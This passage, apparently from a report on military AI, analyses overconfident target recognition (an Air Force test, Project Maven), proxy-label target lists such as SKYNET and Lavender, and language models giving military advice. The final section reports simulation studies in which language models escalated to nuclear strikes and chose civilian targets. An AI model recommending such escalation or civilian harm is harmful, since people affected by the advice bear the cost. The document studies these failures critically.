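Meanwhile, accuracy on the 30 covered classes was 69%. A user who knew only that figure would think the system worked acceptably at steep angles.

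### The Air Force test of 2021

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described such a failure in a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first used data from a sensor that looked for one surface-to-surface missile from a slanted angle. It was then given data from a second sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said that the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but estimated its own accuracy at 90%.

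Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former navy pilot, told Defense One that such brittleness arises when training data contains too much from one vantage point and too little from others. Her explanation is plausible here, but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody outside the Air Force can tell which change caused the failure. Simpson also did not disclose how many pictures the test used.

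Air Force Times reported in 2026 that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions", but the original article describes only a test and contains no sign that the program was ever used in the field.

### Why confidence stays high

A program that is right a quarter of the time would do little harm if its scores also fell to 0.25, because analysts could then discount its flags. The launcher example shows why scores can stay high when accuracy falls. In the original desert, the combined model's average score was 0.95 and it was right 95% of the time, so it was perfectly calibrated. In the new region, the background is unrelated to the vehicle, so the two clues agree in half of the pictures and conflict in the other half. The score is 0.99 when they agree and 0.83 when they conflict, so the average is still 0.91 even though accuracy drops to 50%.

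The model's arithmetic is still correct, but it treats sand as 19-to-1 evidence because that was the right ratio where it trained, and it applies the same ratio in the new region, where sand is common.

An image classifier can give a category a high score even when the picture is unlike anything in its training data. It computes a number for each category and converts these numbers into shares that add up to 1, usually by raising *e* to the power of each number and dividing each result by their sum. If a picture of a tractor produces 6 for "launcher", 2 for "tank" and 1 for "truck", the share for "launcher" is 98%. The formula compares the categories only with each other and does not measure how much the tractor resembles anything in the training data. Detecting unfamiliar inputs requires a separate method.

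This may explain an error in an October 2020 sales demonstration described by Popular Science. An executive of a military sensor company boasted that a targeting algorithm could distinguish military from civilian vehicles, while the video marked a tree and a person walking in a car park as identical targets.

In photographs, the shortcut is often fine texture, according to *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025). Deep networks use such patterns to produce very confident scores, and most shifts away from the training conditions alter these patterns.

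Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They group a model's answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. For the launcher model in the new region, the error is 41 percentage points. Simpson's two figures differ by about 65 points, but they are a general's recollection, not a published measurement.

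Newer models appear to do better. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) compared older and current networks on increasingly altered images and on real-world shifts. The older networks went from overconfident to extremely overconfident, while the current ones changed much less, and many became better calibrated than they had been on familiar images.

That last finding is less reassuring than it sounds, because the current networks tended to be underconfident on familiar images, with confidence scores lower than their accuracy. When accuracy falls towards those scores, calibration improves even if the model has not detected anything unusual. If accuracy fell further, as it did in Shaya's new scenes, the same scores could become too high. Shaya describes the misidentified vehicles in the angle experiment as confident errors, but did not measure the confidence scores.

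### Maven in jungle and snow

Project Maven has been used in more environments than any other military vision system with a public record. Most of the figures for its accuracy are second-hand, and few come with a definition of accuracy.

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that in Somalia, where the software was first used, more than half of its detections were wrong even after operators had begun to find it useful. During one live raid, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had noticed. So a system can be useful even when most of its detections are wrong, provided that somebody checks them. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Katrina Manson explained that the early detections also flickered. The software assessed each video frame separately and might detect an object in one frame but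 miss it in the next. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so these detections must have depended on very small differences in the image.

The algorithms were good enough in desert conditions by the time they reached the Philippines. But in the Philippines, the background was mostly green and the objects were different, and accuracy fell to 30% or lower, Manson told The Wire China. In Ukraine in 2022, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. Retraining raised them again, but Manson did not say by how much.

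The most widely quoted comparison with humans comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report. York (2024), in the Kyiv Independent's *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, cites it as finding that soldiers correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's rate is closer to 60% and drops to 30% in snow. Air Force Times repeats the figures but refers to "objects" instead of tanks and gives a rate below 30% in bad weather generally. York's version is older and more specific, so it is probably closer to what Bloomberg published.

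Neither article states how often Maven flagged a tank that was not there, the error that matters most to people in a vehicle mistaken for one. Neither gives a figure for soldiers in snow, who presumably also do worse, so the gap between 84% and 30% exaggerates Maven's disadvantage in winter by an unknown amount. The comparison is still valuable because human baselines are scarce. Manson said that the Maven team struggled to judge its algorithms partly because it had none. The team also argued that accuracy on a single picture is the wrong measure, because software can search far more territory than people can and pass on possible targets for checking.

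Little is known about how Maven performs now. Air Force Times was still using the 2024 numbers in 2026, after the war with Iran had begun. The same article quotes Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, who said that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. That is much lower than the 70% that Ukraine's defence ministry reports for systems trained on its data. The two figures are for different systems and may rely on different definitions of a target, but Matviyuk has no obvious reason to understate what such products can do.

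### The tanks and the weather

Many discussions of this subject begin with a story in which the US Army trains a neural network to find camouflaged tanks among trees. The network does perfectly on the researchers' own pictures, including ones held back from training, but fails when the Pentagon tries it. The pictures with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

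The neural net tank story probably never happened. Gwern's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back decades and finds no original source for any of them. The versions also contradict each other on whether the network separated American from Russian tanks or real tanks from plywood ones, and on whether it relied on the clouds, the angle of the shadows or the way a laboratory developed the film.

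The tank story most likely began with a question from an audience member. In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, where someone presented a network that detected tanks. Fredkin stood up and suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Gwern thinks the speakers were Kanal and Randall, whose 1964 paper describes a filter that removes overall brightness from the pictures. If so, Fredkin's objection was reasonable but didn't apply to their network. The army then classified the work, so nobody published a rebuttal, and over the years people began to retell Fredkin's suggestion as something that had actually happened.

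Li and colleagues compare their radar results to those of a network that told wolves from huskies by the snow behind them. The wolf and husky story is true but often misreported. Gwern points out that the researchers who built the network made it bad on purpose, to find out whether people would notice.

Gwern argues that dataset bias is real but that the tank story exaggerates it. Developers now routinely even out the brightness of pictures and flip, crop and shift them during training. They start from networks already trained to recognize edges and shapes on a million varied photographs. They can also produce heat maps of the image regions that influenced a decision, which would show if a network was relying on the sky. Gwern adds that if the problem were serious and common, people would have plenty of real examples to cite instead of a fictional one.

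Gwern is surely right about brightness, but the wider claim is less convincing now. Shaya's network had most of these protections (pre-training on photographs, contrast adjustment, flips and shifts), yet it did better in new scenes once the background was removed. Heat maps did expose the problem in MSTAR, where a 2018 study found that a network relied on the background for six of the ten vehicle classes. Networks trained on MSTAR still have this problem, however, and the radar experiments and Maven's record now provide plenty of real examples.

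### What more data and newer models fix

Accuracy rarely falls to zero outside the training conditions. Gwern cites a 2011 experiment by Torralba and Efros in which a car classifier, built with a now-obsolete method, scored 57% on photographs from the collection it was trained on and 36% on those from another.

Li and colleagues report that pre-training on photographs raised ConvNeXt-Tiny's accuracy on the MSTAR test pictures from 55% to 98% and reduced its reliance on the background. But its background share was still 50% afterwards, the highest of the eight networks, and the improvement was measured under MSTAR's own conditions.

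Adding more pictures of the same scenes also helps mainly with those scenes. Shaya used at most 800 training pictures per class and got 90.8% accuracy on ATRNet-STAR, while the dataset's creators trained a ConvNeXt network on all the training data and got 96.0%. In the scene-change test, the creators' networks scored between 12.9% and 33.6%.

A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data that developers then adapt to a particular task. One such model, SARATR-X, learned from about 180,000 radar images before Shaya adapted it to vehicle recognition. On whole pictures from familiar conditions, it nearly matched ConvNeXt. With the vehicle removed, it did better than ConvNeXt, scoring 79.2% against 73.3% on MSTAR and 67.5% against 63.3% on ATRNet-STAR, which suggests that it extracts more from the ground. Shaya guesses that training on radar images teaches a network a great deal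 about terrain. In new scenes, SARATR-X scored only 16.8%. On its creators' own benchmark it scored 19.5%, slightly ahead of ConvNeXt, so the ranking of the two is uncertain, but neither result is close to solving the problem.

A successor, *SARATR-X-v2* (2026), covers twelve benchmarks and performs well despite speckle, the grainy noise typical of radar. The paper states that this does not establish robustness to a different sensor, a different resolution or geometric distortion, and that it addresses calibration only indirectly. Another approach is to separate the vehicle from its surroundings inside the network. *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (2025) does this without hand-drawn vehicle outlines, and reports the best results to date on both MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR. The background helps recognition on MSTAR, so a record score there is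 weak evidence that the separation works, and the scene-change test would provide better evidence.

The remedy with the best record in the field is new data from the place where the system has to work. Such data brought Maven's scores in Ukraine back up. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps describe noticing that an algorithm got worse as the weather changed and telling the developers, who improved it for different conditions. The corps and its contractors were already working in 90-day cycles of development, testing and feedback, and the soldiers knew the system well enough to notice the decline. A unit that receives the same software in the first week of a war has neither that feedback process nor that familiarity, and the confidence scores on its screens may look much as they did in training.

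## How target lists built on indirect signs misidentify people

Intelligence services cannot recognise members of an armed group by sight when they dress like everyone else and sleep at home, so they look for signs of membership in phone calls, journeys and social contacts. Misidentifying a person this way is harder to catch than mistaking a milk tanker for a launcher, because an analyst cannot settle the question by looking at the picture again.

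### How a person gets a score

Analysts start with people they already believe to be members. Software compiles numbers called features for each person, such as how many phones they have used in the past year, how often they travel between two cities and how many of their contacts are believed to be members. A model finds the combinations of features that set the presumed members apart and scores everyone else by the same combinations. The analysts choose a threshold, and everyone who scores above it goes on the list.

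Such a model measures how closely a person's behavior resembles that of known members. Analysts cannot observe membership itself, so they use this measurable resemblance as a proxy label for it.

Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024), on Israel's digital tools in Gaza, describes one version of the method, called positive-unlabelled learning. The description comes from a February 2023 presentation by the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The known members are the positive examples. Everyone else is unlabelled, whether they are civilians or members nobody has found yet, so the training data contains no confirmed civilians.

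The method can still work if the members the service knows about are typical of the rest. If it knows one member in five, a model that predicts who is on the file will give each person a fifth of their true probability of membership, and the developers can multiply by five. This correction fails if the known members are not typical. Human Rights Watch concludes that the process relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". That is too harsh a description of the mathematics, but it is a fair criticism of the assumption that known members are typical, since a service mostly knows the people it had some reason to watch.

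A feature that once helped distinguish fighters from civilians can also stop doing so. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then the commander of Unit 8200, describes a "target machine" and gives examples of incriminating features, such as sharing a chat group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and changing addresses often. Suppose that before a war 40% of fighters and 8% of civilians move house within a year. Having moved then multiplies the odds that someone is a fighter by five. Once bombing has displaced 90% of both groups, moving no longer helps tell them apart, but a model trained before the war still multiplies almost everyone's odds by five.

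### Why a rare trait produces so many wrong names

In a population of 1,000,000 with 30,000 fighters, a classifier that correctly classifies 90% of fighters and 90% of everyone else would flag 27,000 fighters and 97,000 people who are not fighters.

| | Fighters | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 27,000 | 97,000 | 124,000 |
| Not flagged | 3,000 | 873,000 | 876,000 |
| Total | 30,000 | 970,000 | 1,000,000 |

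Only 27,000 of the 124,000 flagged people are fighters, a precision of about 22%. As with the launchers, precision is low because the targets are rare.

Suppose instead that 90% of the names on the list are correct. If the list includes the same 27,000 fighters, it also includes 3,000 other people, which means the classifier wrongly flagged 0.3% of the 970,000 non-fighters. A vendor could describe both systems as "90% accurate", although the first wrongly lists 32 times as many people as the second.

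### SKYNET and the seven couriers

The earliest system of this type with published figures is SKYNET, a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme. Edward Snowden leaked slides about it, dated June 2012, which appear in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015). The analysts wanted to find couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's leaders. They looked for people who used their phones as known couriers did, rather than tracing who called whom. They had data on seven known couriers and about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan.

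They tested their models by training on six couriers and checking whether the model could find the seventh. They also drew 100,000 random phones and assumed that none belonged to a courier. Their first model ranked phones by their distance from the average courier, and it had to flag 20% of the random phones to catch half of the couriers. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reduced that to 0.18%.

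Seven examples are very few, so the analysts looked for more. They searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers in them and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. Adding these numbers to the training data cut the false alarm rate to 0.008%. But the numbers were only loosely labelled as couriers', since a report may mention a courier's number alongside that of a taxi driver or a cousin. The analysts had also chosen the new examples partly by their travel patterns, which the model used as evidence.

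Even a tiny false positive rate can wrongly flag thousands of people when a model screens 55 million phones. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) calculates that a rate of 0.18% would flag about 99,000 people by mistake. A rate of 0.008% would wrongly flag 4,400 phones. If 1,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, the model with the lower rate would find 500 of them, so about 10% of the phones it flagged would be couriers' phones. If only 100 belonged to couriers, that share would be about 1%.

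These error rates are unreliable, partly because they rest on small counts. With seven couriers, each one found or missed changes the miss rate by 14 percentage points, and a false alarm rate of 0.008% among 100,000 phones is eight phones. The statistician Patrick Ball's account in Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* implies that the model was trained on all the ordinary phones before it had to pick out the seventh courier from among them. A random forest can partly memorise its training examples, so a test on the same phones would make false alarms look rarer than they are.

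When the analysts ran the model on the full 55 million, the top-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. The Intercept (2015) reported that Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to al-Qaeda. A reporter who meets militants for work will travel and make calls somewhat as their couriers do, so one would expect a proxy label to produce this kind of false positive.

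The US government had put Zaidan on a watch list as a member of al-Qaeda before SKYNET flagged him, although his case is often described as the machine's mistake. That label affected how the analysts saw the match, which they presented as a demonstration of what SKYNET could do. Another reason for their confidence was that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already under surveillance, when a random 500 would have included fewer than one. The overlap is a real signal that the model's scores matched the NSA's earlier suspicions, but it doesn't show that those suspicions were right.

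How the NSA used SKYNET is disputed. The slides indicate that the agency tested a method whose flags would mostly have been wrong, but they are not evidence that anyone died because of it. They describe the results as preliminary and do not connect a score with a strike, and the NSA declined to tell The Intercept how it used the information. Critics point to Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, who said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". *Probabilistic mistakes kill (possibly many innocents)* (2016) argues that the agency threatened thousands of lives by committing the base-rate fallacy, which means ignoring how rare terrorists are. The analysts did not ignore the base rate entirely, however, because they also checked the top of the ranking of all 55 million phones.

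### Lavender and the list of 37,000

Israel reportedly used a similar method in its Lavender system, leading to mass bombing. *‘Lavender’* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, is based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war. They said that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people, most of them suspected junior members of Hamas. According to Fortune (2024), +972 also shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, so the April 2024 reports by +972 and the Guardian are effectively one source.

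The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90% were correctly identified as affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the list without examining the underlying intelligence.

The 10% error rate is the share of people on Lavender's list of 37,000 who were flagged by mistake. It cannot be the share of civilians who were flagged, because Gaza had about 2.3 million inhabitants and 10% of its civilians would have been well over 200,000 people. If the sample was sound, Lavender wrongly flagged fewer than two civilians in every thousand. That would make it far better than the imaginary classifier in the table, but it would still have put 3,700 people on a list of bombing targets by mistake.

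There are good reasons to doubt the 10% figure. With a sample of 300, the true number of wrong names could, by chance alone, be anywhere between roughly 2,500 and 5,000. A larger doubt is that the checkers looked for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government. +972 treats the 10% as people outside Hamas's military wing, but a police officer could be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to that wing. If the checkers used the same broad definition as the people who trained the system, they would have counted many of its errors as correct.

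The threshold for an attack also varied. A senior officer, whom +972 calls B., said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", under constant pressure from superiors to supply more. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, B. said, the machine began to list civil defence workers and police officers as targets.

An accuracy check made at one threshold does not apply to a lower one, because lowering the threshold adds less certain names. Suppose 90% of the first 20,000 names are correct, and a lower threshold adds 17,000 names of which 60% are correct. The list then contains 8,800 wrong names, or 24%, while the original sample still shows a 10% error rate. The officers gave no figures for how precision changed, so the size of this effect in Gaza is unknown.

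The figure of 3,700 is also not a death toll. One officer said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. Another said that, some weeks into the war, tens of thousands of names went into the software that tracked people to their homes. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and neither gives the number of listed people whom the army attacked.

### When "member" includes a civil defence worker

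A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom the source did not consider militants.

Labelling civil defence workers as members of an armed group can also raise the scores of people outside the training file. Suppose the file holds 800 fighters and 200 civil defence workers, all labelled as members. All the workers' phones show the same pattern of long shifts, calls from a dispatcher and sudden journeys towards explosions. Only 1% of the fighters and 1% of the general population have this pattern. In the file, 208 of the 1,000 "members" have it, so the model treats it as 21 times as common among members as among other people. If someone's initial chance of membership is 3%, the pattern alone raises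 their score to 39%. If the file had left out the 200 workers, the score would have stayed at 3%.

Ambulance crews and electricity repair teams were not in the training data, but they get the same increase in their scores because their phones show the same patterns as civil defence workers' phones. The source told +972 that even someone who considers civil defence workers legitimate targets should worry, because training the system on their communications makes it more likely to select other civilians by mistake.

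Human Rights Watch argues that the definition could be even wider. In the West Bank, the Israeli military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as terrorist groups and detained people for belonging to them. If the developers used similar definitions in Gaza, the labels would include people with no link to fighting. Human Rights Watch does not claim to have seen the training data.

B. said the army needed Lavender because Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. The known members in the training data were therefore presumably more senior on average than the people the system had to find. A battalion commander and a new recruit probably differ a good deal in whom they call and how often they change phones. Positive-unlabelled learning requires the known members to be typical, which looks doubtful here.

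Many of Lavender's reported errors came from the operational data that linked phone numbers to people, not from training. B. said that most of the errors occurred when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, and the army then bombed the man carrying it. The model may have scored the original owner correctly. Other wrongly flagged people shared a name and nickname with an operative.

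The obvious remedy is to corroborate each identification with another source. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* recommends this unless the model's certainty is close to 100%, and preferably even then. It gives phone signals and human informants as examples. Informants would help, but phone signals would add little if the score already came from phone data, because the second check would repeat the first one's error.

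### What the Israeli military disputes

The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) calls the claim that Lavender autonomously selects targets "completely false". It published this reply in June 2024 and last updated it in October 2026.

| | Officers quoted by +972 | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A system that rates people by likelihood of being a militant | A database that cross-references existing intelligence |
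| What inclusion means | Above the threshold, the person becomes a target | Inclusion alone can never identify a target |
| Who checks | For junior targets, an officer confirms that the target is male | An analyst identifies each target and an authorised officer approves it |
| Share of wrong names | About 10% in a sample | No figure |

The IDF and the officers agree that a system called Lavender exists and that intelligence analysts use it to find information about members of armed groups in Gaza. They disagree about whether it ranks people, and the evidence favours the officers. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science centre described a machine that compares people with known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." The lecturer did not name the machine, and Human Rights Watch says only that it believes this was Lavender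 or a tool built on the same technology. Like the IDF, the lecturer stressed that people make the final decisions.

The dispute over checking is harder to resolve because the IDF describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. Both accounts could be accurate. Testimony from six officers and a written procedure cannot establish how often people across the army followed that procedure under pressure. The IDF could help resolve the dispute by releasing the results of the sample check or the number of names that analysts rejected.

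Later reports have added less evidence than their number suggests. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks, relies on +972 for its account of Lavender. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) questions the system's accuracy and reports the account of a man named Obeid, who said that the army killed his family on the basis of AI-generated information. Obeid can testify to the deaths, but a survivor cannot see which tool, if any, put a name on a list.

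### Men of fighting age

The officers said that the army spent about 20 seconds on each junior target and checked only the person's sex. They said it checked this because it assumed that the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad had no women, so any woman on the list had to be a mistake.

If half of the million people in the earlier table are women and girls, and none of them are fighters, this check takes about 50,000 of the 97,000 wrong names off the list and raises precision from 22% to 36%. An age limit would help too. If the population includes 200,000 men of fighting age, and all 30,000 fighters are among them, removing everyone else from the list leaves 27,000 fighters and 17,000 other men, a precision of 61%.

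Sex and age do help predict who fights, which is probably why the assumption persists. But 170,000 of those 200,000 men, or 85%, are not fighters, and the check cannot clear any of the 17,000 whom the classifier wrongly flagged. It treats a trait that nearly all fighters share as though few other people shared it, even though the law presumes a person to be a civilian in case of doubt.

Training data can lead a model to associate being male with membership in an armed group, even if no one enters "male" as a feature. If nearly all the known members are men, the model can learn to treat whatever distinguishes men's routines from women's, such as certain jobs or late journeys, as a sign of membership.

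Records of past strikes can also lead to misidentification. The blog emptywheel complained that American intelligence agencies did not have to account properly for the unidentified "military aged males" whom their drones killed. If an army records such men as militants by default and developers later use the records as training examples, each strike adds a label that helps justify the next one. No public evidence shows that this has happened in a particular system.

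Most writing on the subject describes possible errors of this kind. The Global Observatory's *AI is Often Biased* (2021) warns that facial recognition could make men "hyper-visible as targets" whether or not they are combatants, and that a system may fail to recognise a woman of colour near a fortification as human. According to Biometric Update's *bias in AI reflects the decisions of its makers*, the political scientist Ingvild Bode expects military systems to misjudge some people as combatants because of their age, gender or skin tone, but notes that few studies exist. SIPRI based its findings on the subject on expert interviews and a workshop, according to ICRC's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025), so they are informed judgments rather than measurements of any system's output.

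A factsheet by UNIDIR (2024) cites a review of 133 AI systems that found gender bias in 44% of them. The review covered many sectors, so it makes gender bias in military systems more plausible but doesn't measure how often it occurs in targeting.

The best available evidence comes from Lavender, and it mainly concerns the people using the system. Once Lavender had marked someone, officers checked only that the target was male, so being male took the place of any further evidence. Reaching Critical Will's *Presentation on the legal and humanitarian implications of bias in military AI* describes this check as categorising all men as militants, which overstates it, since officers applied it only to people Lavender had already marked.

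One officer said that Lavender marked some minors because nobody had set a minimum age. Operatives are normally over 17, the officer said, "but that was not a condition".

An army could use its own data to test whether Lavender scored civilian men higher than civilian women with similar phone records. It would match known civilian men and women whose calls, journeys and contacts are alike, then compare how often the system flags each group at the same threshold. No army has published such a comparison.

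## How language models bring skewed judgments into military advice

An analyst can check whether a classifier has correctly identified a launcher by looking at the picture. If a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, recommends that a commander threaten a blockade, the analyst has no comparable way to check the advice. Developers train these models on more text than anyone could read, most of it civilian, and nobody labels the passages as good or bad military advice. A skew therefore appears as a tendency across many answers, such as recommending force to one country more often than to another.

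### From text to advice

In pre-training, the first of two training stages, the model processes a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word. As with the launcher classifier, the penalty grows as the probability given to the right answer falls. The right answer here is the word that actually came next. Suppose 800 of 1,000 passages about border crises continue with a military response and 200 with talks. The average penalty is lowest when the model gives the military response a probability of 0.8. But writers presumably pay more attention to crises that led to fighting than to those that did not, so 80% may be far above the real rate of military responses. A government also could not determine what it ought to do from the real rate.

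In post-training, developers adjust the model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. These comparisons are training data too, and a preference for cautious answers to everyday questions can carry over to questions about war.

The answer also depends on the wording of the question (the prompt) and on chance, because the software usually draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities. The software divides the model's raw scores by a setting called temperature before converting them into probabilities, so a lower temperature leaves less to chance. If the choice is between "negotiate", with a raw score of 2, and "mobilise", with a score of 1, the software picks "negotiate" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1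 and more than 99% of the time at 0.2. Lowering the temperature makes the advice more repeatable but does not improve its quality.

### What armed forces use language models for

The most detailed public accounts concern Claude, which was added to the Maven Smart System in late 2024. According to Klare, commanders can use Maven with Claude to list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can review damage reports and produce new lists within minutes. The New York Times (2026) describes a narrower role, in which Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The accounts are compatible if an officer has to turn each point of interest into a target. Neither account explains whether Claude or another part of Maven performs each step.

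Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven also generates courses of action, including attack routes and munitions. Klare's account of the speech does not connect this function to a language model.

Other programmes are designed for planning. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists Defense Llama, a version of Meta's model that the company Scale AI adapted for strategic planning, and Thunderforge, a pilot project for the American commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. The Pentagon wants Thunderforge to draft operations plans and test them in automated wargames. These descriptions come from contracts and announcements, so they are better evidence of what the Pentagon intends than of what its staff do.

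The companies that supply the models also change. Klare reports that by May 2026 the Pentagon had barred Anthropic and recruited OpenAI and other companies to take over its role. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that xAI has agreed to let the military use its model, Grok, in classified systems. Replacing one model with another could change the advice even if the rest of the software stays the same.

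### Crisis games

Researchers have mostly looked for skewed advice by having models play out fictional crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of one model each run a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Each copy received a description of its country's goals and chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models, running each through ten games from each of three starting points, one of which involved no initial conflict.

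They gave each action a score: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for neutral steps, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated at first, and none showed a significant decline in escalation over the two weeks. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10 to 26, and 0.2% of its actions were nuclear strikes. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched a nuclear strike.

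These models are obsolete, but their results still show that an average escalation score can hide the most important difference between models, which is how often they launch nuclear strikes. In the neutral scenario, nuclear strikes made up 7% of the actions taken by GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without post-training, or about 20 per game. Its average score was slightly lower than GPT-3.5's (19.1 against 20.9) because GPT-3.5 took many more minor hostile steps, and the points added up.

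*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

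At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a nuclear action with a more extreme one.

Press coverage made these results less clear. Axios reported that all the models used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly all the simulations, but GPT-5.2 did so in only 64% of its games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the 95% figure to threats. Payne gives that percentage for games in which both sides made nuclear signals and also for games in which at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon.

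The rules explain part of the escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference in force, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that played to win therefore had good reason to escalate. One side's briefing also described the opposing leader's tolerance for risk as "dangerously high". No humans played under the same rules, so nobody knows whether humans would have been more restrained.

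But the rules cannot explain the differences between models. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a crisis over an alliance, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Deadlines seemed to strongly affect how this model played. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in all games with one, while its win rate rose from 0% to 75%. Payne notes that the deadlines were built into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

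Drinkall's experiment is closer to targeting. In 90 simulated crises, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 all selected civilian objects as targets. Llama chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, and Gemini chose 0.90. Drinkall's scoring assigned the models' choices an average of 16.5 civilian casualties in the early turns and 27.7 in the late ones. A test with only one question about the start of a crisis would miss such a rise.

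### Advice by country and type of action

It is easier to change one thing at a time in a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions, than in a game, where many influences mix. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), a project of CSIS and Scale AI, tested seven models on 66,473 questions, made by putting different countries into 400 scenarios. In one scenario, a country has declared a border treaty void, and the model has to recommend either accepting the border or sending troops into the disputed area.

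When the choice was between force and no force, three of the models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B) recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended it that often to China, India or Russia. The pattern largely held in the scenarios that all five countries shared.

The models recommended cooperation to each of the five countries more than 75% of the time, but somewhat less often to China, India and Russia than to the United States and Britain. The two Western countries received more cooperative advice about agreements, but also more forceful advice in disputes. Jensen and colleagues suggest that the models may associate different behaviour with different types of government, perhaps because of their training data, but did not test this.

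When the researchers added a middle option to the questions about intervening abroad, every model became less likely to recommend the most extensive intervention. Two planners could therefore get different advice about the same crisis if one gave the model two options and the other gave it three.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a newer test by the same group, covers 151 scenarios and eight models, each of which answered every prompt five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% when advising Pakistan and 10% when advising the United States, the lowest share among the nine nuclear-armed states. In the 2025 benchmark, the United States had received some of the most forceful advice. This difference makes it risky to assume that models in general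 are biased in the same direction, but it does not show that a bias reversed, because the two tests used different models and different kinds of force.

These differences may reflect states' actual policies rather than bias. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use against a conventional attack, and in a sample of answers that the researchers reviewed, a quarter of those for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Knowledge of a state's policy helps an analyst predict what that state will do, but it is less useful to a government that wants to know whether its own policy is wise.

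A buyer can also infer little from a model's restraint in one area about how it will behave in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios and never recommended nuclear use, but it rejected arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. All eight models date from before mid-2026, and Jensen and colleagues warn that their results apply only to the versions they tested.

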